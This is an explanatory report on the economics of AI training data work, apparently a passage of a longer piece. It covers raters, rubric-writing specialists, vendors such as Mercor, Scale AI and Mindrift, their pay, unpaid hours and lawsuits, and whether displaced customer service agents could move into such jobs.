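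Part of the delay dates from 2025, when the board had too few members to decide cases after President Trump removed one of them. It has since resumed work. On April 8, 2026, it ruled that Google and the contractor Accenture Flex were joint employers of a group of writers and design analysts and had to bargain with the Alphabet Workers Union, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026).

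Smith (2026) reports in *Google Will Appeal NLRB's Joint Employer Ruling* that Google said it did not object to the Accenture employees forming a union but was not their employer. If the courts uphold the ruling, GlobalLogic's raters could also try to argue that Google is their joint employer, but they would have to show that it controls their work to a similar degree. Fraizer points out that even if the raters won a contract with GlobalLogic, Google could stop using the company.

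### Is AI replacing better jobs with worse ones?

TechEquity argues that AI is eliminating good tech industry jobs, both direct and contract, while creating "many more lower-quality jobs" in content moderation and data training. Vendors supply these workers, often from countries with weaker labor laws. On this view, people move from secure, well-paid work to insecure, badly paid work, nearly the opposite of what Foody predicts.

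The evidence that AI removed the good jobs is weak. TechEquity cites more than 448,000 layoffs at technology companies in the two years to early 2024, but that total covers layoffs for any reason. Its clearest case is Duolingo, the language-learning company, which cut 10% of its contractors and named AI as one of the main reasons.

"Many more" is also hard to support. The survey report estimates the data workforce behind the leading AI models at "likely tens of thousands", based on vendors that operate in the United States. Shannon Wait, a union organizer, thinks Google may use up to 12,000 AI workers across all its contractors. If 50,000 Americans did data work for the survey's 29 paid hours a week, their work would equal about 36,000 full-time jobs, or 16% of the 229,000 that customer service lost between 2023 and 2025. Some of the 36,000 would not be new either, since search companies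 employed raters long before chatbots.

TechEquity's claim about job quality is better supported, though whether rating is worse depends on the job a person is leaving. Rating is clearly worse than a permanent job at a technology company. But many of the 48 contract workers TechEquity interviewed in late 2023 said they earned more than in their previous jobs. The group included programmers and designers, so their answers are weak evidence about raters. A retail worker on $13 an hour could earn more in a generalist job at GlobalLogic, while the typical customer service representative would earn less.

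It is less clear that these jobs are getting worse. New super raters at GlobalLogic earn less than the first ones did, but pay at the bottom has risen. In 2023, pay for some raters of Google's search results rose from $10 to $14 an hour after a union campaign. TechEquity bases its claim that the jobs are getting worse partly on two rounds of interviews, in which the second group gave harsher warnings about contract work. This is weak evidence because each round had different people and the second had only 48.

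Workers can move into data work without losing their jobs, as one of TechEquity's interviews shows. A senior writer it calls Marianne oversaw contract writers at a large technology company. Without warning, the company moved all the writers on her team to its generative AI tool, and they became data workers. Marianne and the other senior writers had to do twice the work with only 50% more time. A company could do the same with a customer service team, and neither layoff statistics nor vacancy figures would show it.

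The contracts may better explain the low quality of these jobs, since people doing the same rating work get very different terms. Raters whom GlobalLogic hired through staffing agencies earned about two thirds as much as their colleagues, according to Fraizer. Contract workers can also win better terms. In 2024, Accenture staff who work on Google Help, Google's online support pages, negotiated guaranteed remote work, 30 days' notice of layoffs and six weeks of severance pay. TechEquity has asked hundreds of companies to improve contracts by voluntarily adopting a standard it wrote, and one changed its practices.

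## Mercor, Scale AI and xAI: generalist and specialist trainers

GlobalLogic's raters mostly judged answers that a model had written. Generalists could do this work because anyone fluent in a language can usually tell which of two replies is clearer. AI developers now spend much of their money on specialists, who write the tests that models have to pass. A displaced call center agent's chances therefore depend partly on whether vendors treat years of customer service as a specialty.

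### Why developers turned to specialists

In a March 2026 feature for The Verge, Josh Dzieza dates the change to early 2025, when people in the industry began to worry that AI progress was leveling off. Training on human preferences had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. A rater can easily see that an answer about taxes is well organized, but may not notice that it cites the wrong rule. Software was the exception, because a computer can run a program and check whether it works, which lets a model learn to code by trial and error. Few other jobs have such a test, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write rubrics that serve as one.

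Rubrics also make it more affordable to use highly paid specialists. Suppose a generalist on $15 an hour takes five minutes to compare two answers, which costs $1.25 per judgment. A lawyer on $100 an hour who spends four hours writing a rubric costs $400, but a model can use that rubric to grade a thousand attempts for little more than the cost of running it. That works out to about 40 cents per judgment, and the lawyer becomes cheaper than the generalist after 320 attempts. Models can also now make many simple comparisons, which further reduces the work available to generalists.

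xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, dismissed about 500 generalist annotators in September 2025 while it was recruiting specialists. One of its trainers around that time was Khaleda Khan, a Canadian journalist who appears in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*. She corrected transcripts of different accents, flagged unnatural phrasing and traced how Grok had arrived at false answers about the news. xAI did not renew her contract after six months.

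Scale AI's cuts are weaker evidence of the shift. The company cut about 200 employees and 500 contractors in July 2025, but Meta had just bought nearly half of it, and some of its other customers were leaving.

Antonio Casilli, a sociologist at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, thinks companies have always hired data workers with advanced degrees and now advertise the fact. He told reporters for the Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025) that in more than ten years of research he had met people with master's and doctoral degrees who were labeling images. Joan Kinyua, who has worked for more than 20 platforms in Kenya, said, "You can have a PhD, but you're doing annotation".

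He was right that the shift was far from complete in 2025. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) includes an October 2025 survey of 914 Americans who work on Outlier, Scale AI's platform. Only 3% said they contributed most to rubric projects, compared with 21% for language, 18% for creative writing and 13% for generalist work. Some of the language and writing specialists may also have written rubrics.

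Spending on specialists has grown quickly since then. Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, now supplies AI developers with lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs. Its gross revenue from AI training reached an annual rate of nearly $1 billion in 2026, up from $550 million in January, according to The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. Much of that revenue presumably goes to the contractors.

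### How Mercor hires and how projects end

Mercor started in 2023 by using AI interviews to match engineers abroad with technology firms. It moved into training data after AI developers kept asking it for professionals. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers, most of whom, including Katya, used pseudonyms. Katya had gone from journalism into content marketing, where AI then automated much of the work. She found Mercor through a recruiter's LinkedIn post offering copywriting at $45 an hour and up, and an AI interviewer named Melvin asked her about her résumé on camera.

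A few weeks later Mercor offered her a contract, which required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She joined hundreds of people writing prompts, ideal replies and rubrics, and each task took several hours. She enjoyed the work and thought the pay was very good. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and canceled it a few days later. She had planned to use the money for the first and last month's rent on an apartment.

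Projects stop and start because of how developers use the data. A developer finds that its model is weak in chemistry and asks a vendor for chemists. The chemists work until there is enough data for a batch, then wait while the developer trains on it and checks the results. The developer may then want a slightly different kind of data, only organic chemists, or nothing more. If the new instructions make each task slower, the vendor's original price is too low, so the vendor cuts pay or shortens the time allowed. Nearly every worker Dzieza spoke to said pay fell and demands rose as projects went on.

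The monitoring software, Insightful, tracks working time to the second, and Mercor can deduct time the software classes as unproductive. Mercor says it needs the software to record hours accurately and to catch people who use AI to do the work. Chris, who used to draft episodes of a reality TV show, switched the software off and worked unpaid to meet his targets. Another contractor's target fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half. A contractor on $50 an hour who takes five hours over a task that pays for three and a half effectively earns $35 an hour.

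Specialists can also run out of things to teach the models. Developers often want rubrics only for tasks their models fail, so a trainer has to find a question the model gets wrong before writing a rubric. A worker with a master's degree in linguistics used to submit three or four rubrics a week. By late 2025, the models could find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he tried, and he submitted one a week at best. The project ended, and he had been out of work for five months when Dzieza's article came out. The openings he saw were for medical experts, human resources managers and teachers.

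Mercor has also hired thousands of generalists. About 5,000 people worked on one project, Musen, tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour, almost the median wage of an American customer service representative. On November 11, 2025, Mercor told them the project was ending and offered them similar work on a new one at $16 an hour, according to *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025). One contractor told Business Insider that managers had earlier said the client was happy and had extended the work to the end of the year.

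The new rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor would not recruit in those states but that people already on the project could continue at $16. Mercor classifies these workers as independent contractors, who are not entitled to the minimum wage. In the six months before Dzieza's article, workers filed three class actions against Mercor, arguing that it controls them too closely for that classification to be correct.

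Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that project-based work can "extend, pause, or end at any time" as clients' needs change. She said many complaints came from people who expected it to be like a full-time job.

Vendors have little reason to hire only as many people as they need. An AI interview costs almost nothing, contractors waiting for work cost nothing, and with a surplus, someone will always take a task quickly. Katya applied for dozens of projects and got three. She eventually applied for a job at a coffee shop, where she would at least know her hours each week, but then one of her projects restarted. If she had taken the job, she would have moved from AI training into service work, the reverse of the move in question.

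### What the average contractor earns

In October 2025 Mercor said that it managed more than 30,000 contractors and paid them more than $1.5 million a day, Business Insider reported the following month. That is about $50 per contractor per day, though the average is approximate because Mercor gave both figures only as "more than". According to Mercor in an undated job advertisement on Harvard's careers site, more than 30,000 experts earn over $2 million a day between them, or about $67 each.

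Mercor's contractors earn about $470 a week if the company averaged the $2 million over all seven days, or about $330 if it counted only working days. Both amounts are close to the $435 for a median week in the union survey of American raters, and roughly half the $861 that a full-time customer service representative earns.

Mercor's hourly rates are usually much higher than a rater's, so its contractors must be getting few hours. At $50 an hour, $470 a week is a little over nine hours' work, so all 30,000 contractors would be doing the work of about 7,000 full-time employees. Even if all of them had been customer service representatives in the United States, they would replace only about 3% of the 229,000 full-time jobs the occupation lost between 2023 and 2025.

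Pay also varies widely around the average. Dzieza met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month training AI. If one in ten of Mercor's contractors earned that much, they would receive about half of the $2 million, and the other 27,000 would average less than $40 a day.

### What the hourly rates mean

Payroll records show trainers' actual hourly pay better than advertisements do. Cunningham (2026), in *Teaching AI to think*, counts 70,000 AI trainers in data from Deel, which sells payroll services for contractors. For each trainer who earns $100 an hour or more, about five earn $15 to $20. Deel profits when this kind of work grows, and its data probably miss trainers whom vendors pay in other ways.

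Deel sorts trainers into nine types: generalist, mathematician, biologist, physicist, software tester, translator, chemist, psychologist and doctor. A former support agent would presumably be a generalist. Cunningham expects automation to put the most pressure on work that pays $15 to $20.

In the United States, the median male trainer in Deel's data earns $50 an hour and the median female trainer $30. Deel attributes the gap to specialty, since women hold 55% of psychologist roles but only 26% of mathematician roles. *From Double to Triple Burden* (Mushro, 2025) describes unequal access to higher-skilled tasks among annotators in Latin America, but its survey covered only 30 people.

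Advertised rates look much higher than those in the payroll data. On December 5, 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) listed 4,968 openings with a median rate of $50 an hour. The site earns referral fees, so it benefits when people apply. At the top of the market, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

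Advertisements and payrolls can differ this much because advertisements don't show how many people each project needs. If one advertisement is for a single lawyer at $400 and another is for 5,000 video taggers at $16, the median advertised rate is $208, but almost everyone hired earns $16.

Rates for the same kind of work also depend heavily on the vendor. According to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, the best-paying platform typically offered 4.35 times as much as the worst for openings that Americans could apply for in early December. In law, medicine and finance, rates ranged from $24 to $300. An experienced trainer who can compare vendors may gain more by switching than by improving her skills, if her confidentiality agreement lets her show what she has done. Only 18% of the site's openings accept applicants worldwide, so many of the others would be closed to an agent in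 Manila.

### Who takes the work

The people in these accounts come mainly from writing, design, teaching and other professions. Lindsay, a graphic designer in her fifties, told Dzieza that she lost 85% of her work within a year, which she blames on AI, and that she "swallowed [her] hatred and signed up" with Mercor. Mercor's contractors have also included Peter Valdes-Dapena, a car journalist who was laid off in 2024, and Katie Williams, a 30-year-old video editor who captioned and rated clips, according to Futurism.

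AI work pays some journalists better than journalism does, but not others. Khan earned more at xAI, and Darius Osborne, an American graduate who labels AI-generated videos for Meta, also earned more from AI work. Bettina Blass in Germany and Bisma Farooq in India told the Reuters Institute that freelance journalism usually paid them better than AI work. Blass worked by the hour for a startup and Farooq was paid by the task.

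In Oxford Economics' survey of Outlier workers, 84% had at least a bachelor's degree, twice the share in the US workforce, and more than 40% had a master's or doctorate. About 12% were 55 or older, Lindsay's age group. Scale AI paid for the study and helped prepare the questions. Oxford Economics emailed a random selection of Outlier's annotators but did not publish how many replied. People who had given up on the platform were probably less likely to answer.

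Oxford Economics reports that 94% of respondents had some other professional or educational activity. That figure includes retired people, full-time caregivers and those whose only other work is freelancing, so it doesn't show that the work is usually a sideline. Only 35% had a full-time or part-time job elsewhere, and another 15% were self-employed. Sixteen percent did only other freelance work and were looking for a job. Many Outlier workers seem to rely on a mix of insecure sources of income, as Katya did.

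Respondents worked longer weekly hours than Mercor's figures imply. They averaged about 19 hours, based on the midpoint of the band each chose, but this includes onboarding and research that may be unpaid. The industry's revenue also limits their pay. Oxford Economics estimates that the US market was worth $2.7 billion to $5 billion in 2024. If vendors had passed on all of the $3.8 billion midpoint to the roughly 200,000 people who earned money from annotation, each would have received $19,000, or about $365 a week over a full year. The real average must have been lower because vendors have other costs, though many annotators probably worked for only part of the year.

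None of these sources identifies a former call center agent among the trainers. The closest evidence is LinkedIn's data on jobs that Americans started between January 2023 and July 2025. New data annotators had most commonly been content managers, editors and data analysts, according to NewsNation's *These are the 10 fastest-growing jobs in the US, LinkedIn says*. Customer service could still be fourth or fifth, because the list gives only three jobs and part-time trainers often leave their training work off their profiles.

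In an Oxford Economics survey of Outlier workers, 19% of those who had other work were in education and training, the most common field, followed by 16% in arts and media. Oxford Economics did not publish their previous occupations. When asked which skills mattered most, 94% named attention to detail and 88% the ability to follow complex guidelines, while only 39% named subject expertise. Good support agents have both of the top two skills. About one in six respondents had no bachelor's degree, so lacking one does not rule agents out.

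Some people who come to AI training from service jobs are not typical service workers. A woman whom Futurism calls Jen, who has a PhD from an Ivy League university, was working as a cashier and substitute teacher when she applied for a Mercor project at $55 an hour. A survey that asked only for her last job could count her as a service worker moving into AI, even though she was competing for the work with a PhD, which few cashiers have.

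### Job advertisements without jobs

The number of openings is a poor guide to the number of jobs. Mindrift, a data work platform owned by the Dutch-based company Nebius, published more than 5,770 advertisements for AI tutors and trainers between mid-March and mid-July 2025. Reporters on the Pulitzer Center's investigation told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that they collected the advertisements after noticing hundreds of Mindrift roles a day on LinkedIn. The advertisements had only 238 different titles, an average of about 24 for each. Some slightly different titles had the same description, and Mindrift repeated titles across 62 countries.

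None of them promised any work. Mindrift pays for each task completed accurately, and workers said they had waited weeks or months after joining without receiving a task. Tasneem, in South Africa, described a project where people posted an elephant emoji to show interest and only the quickest got in. When Mindrift celebrated its 10,000th member in July 2025, she took it as bad news because each new member was another competitor.

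Mindrift's spokesperson said that the number of tasks fluctuates, and that some people start at once while others have to wait for a suitable project. The company said it posts roles in many regions because freelancers anywhere can do them, and that it needs a large pool because contributors typically work only a few hours a week. That last explanation undermines the claim about displaced workers more than the reporters' criticism does, because the few hours a week that Mindrift expects cannot replace a full-time job.

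Casilli thinks the advertisements are also meant for investors, who see them on LinkedIn and conclude that the company is growing. Adio Dinika, a researcher at the Distributed AI Research Institute, thinks vendors want large pools of workers to attract big clients, and says that small workers' cooperatives struggle to win contracts because they have too few workers. Neither presented evidence of what Mindrift's managers intended, but the advertisements would have these effects regardless.

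Outlier had more than 42,000 advertisements on LinkedIn on one day in May 2025, and DataAnnotation, which belongs to Surge AI, had more than 5,000 on a day in July. AITraining.jobs found fewer than 5,000 open roles across 60 platforms in December 2026. Duplicates and different counting methods probably explain most of the difference, so a study that counted these advertisements as vacancies could be wrong by a factor of ten.

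### Unpaid hours and withheld pay

Even people who get tasks are not always paid for all their time. For AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, two reporters contacted over 200 data workers on four continents and interviewed more than 50 who had worked for Outlier or its competitors. John, who was about to start a PhD in Brighton, England, joined Outlier at $15 an hour. Over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, so he earned about $11.25 an hour overall, below the UK minimum wage.

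Other Outlier workers estimated their hourly pay, counting unpaid time, at about $4 in Portugal, less than $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany. These are individual guesses, and people who agree to talk to reporters may have had worse experiences than most, but the causes they describe are consistent. Outlier sets a time limit for each task and pays a lower rate after that. On some projects, it pays nothing if the worker also runs out of overtime. An American teacher with a PhD spent two hours reworking a document and faced getting nothing for it because she could not find the last error before time ran out.

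Some workers said platforms kept money they had already earned. An Outlier worker in India was waiting to be paid an estimated $20 to $30 when the company suspended his account for an unspecified breach of policy, and he never received the money. Mindrift blocked the account of a Nigerian worker who goes by Blessing, and she lost access to about $140. She told the Pulitzer Center's reporters that she had asked which rule she had broken and never got an answer. These sums are small next to an American salary, but a displaced worker with no other income might be counting on them.

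Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch's questions about wage theft but did not answer the specific ones. Its general manager, Xiaote Zhu, has said that tens of thousands of contributors earned hundreds of millions of dollars in a year. The average could have been about $2,200 each if 90,000 people shared $200 million, or $45,000 each if 20,000 people shared $900 million.

Steve McKinney, a former contractor, sued Scale AI in December 2024, alleging that it promised him $25 an hour and paid only part of it. In an October 2024 case, workers alleged that Scale AI, Outlier and a staffing company had dismissed more than 500 people without the 60 days' notice the law requires. By March 2026 Scale AI was settling lawsuits that accused it of wrongly treating workers as contractors, according to Dzieza.

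### Openings for customer service workers

In 2026 some vendors started to treat customer service as a specialty. LinkedIn launched a marketplace for AI trainers in April to compete with Mercor and Scale AI, according to TechCentral.ie's *LinkedIn launches AI job market to challenge the sector* (2026). Its listings since then include *Customer Service Representative AI Trainer* (2026), for support staff, and *Counter and Rental Clerk AI Trainer* (2026), for rental counter workers.

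xAI advertised for a support specialist in *Business Expert* (2026), about seven months after it dismissed its generalists. Mercor's listings include *Experienced Customer Support Expert* for people from banking, *Customer Service Expert* and *Customer Service Support Specialist*.

| Company | Experience wanted | Advertised hourly pay | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Customer service, at least three years | about $100 | Part-time, paid per project |
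| LinkedIn | Counter and rental clerks | $50 | Part-time, project-based |
| Mercor | Customer support in banking | $110 | Hourly contract |
| Mercor | Customer service | $60–$80 | 30–40 hours a week for 3–4 weeks |
| Mercor | Customer support | $40–$55 | Contract |
| xAI | Customer support and customer success | $35–$90 | Remote |

All of these rates are well above the $21.53 median for customer service representatives, so AI developers will pay for a call center agent's knowledge. The $40 to $55 opening at Mercor also closely matches what Foody described. The trainer invents support cases with a known correct answer, including refunds and policy exceptions, and writes rubrics to test whether an AI agent handles them properly.

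The trainer in LinkedIn's opening would judge the career advice that AI gives to customer service workers, such as how to become a supervisor. LinkedIn pays by the project, and its $100 an hour is an estimate based on how long it expects the work to take, so a slower worker would earn less per hour.

The Mercor contract that lasts three to four weeks would pay $5,400 to $12,800 in total. A customer service representative on the median wage earns that in about six to 15 weeks, before allowing for the extra payroll tax that contractors pay. A displaced agent who got this contract would earn more than in an ordinary support job if she found similar work within that time. If it took her half a year, as it may well have for the linguist, she would earn less.

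Getting the work may be the harder part. LinkedIn wanted at least three years' experience and recent practice. Most call center jobs last much less time than that, so many former agents would qualify only if they had held several. LinkedIn's support opening and Mercor's banking one were also limited to the United States, which excludes call center workers in the Philippines and most others worldwide.

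No vendor has published how many support specialists it hired. If Mercor hired 200 people for its short contract, at 35 hours a week for three and a half weeks, they would work 24,500 hours, about as much as 12 full-time employees work in a year. A large call center can lose that many agents to ordinary turnover in a few weeks.

The openings also close quickly. Mercor stopped accepting applications for another listing called *Customer Service Expert* and sent applicants to a "talent network" for business operations, which it describes as "not a specific job opening". It keeps the network open whether or not it has a project that week. On a similar listing for people with customer support experience in critical infrastructure, Mercor expected 20 to 40 hours a week and said it could shorten the project or end it early.
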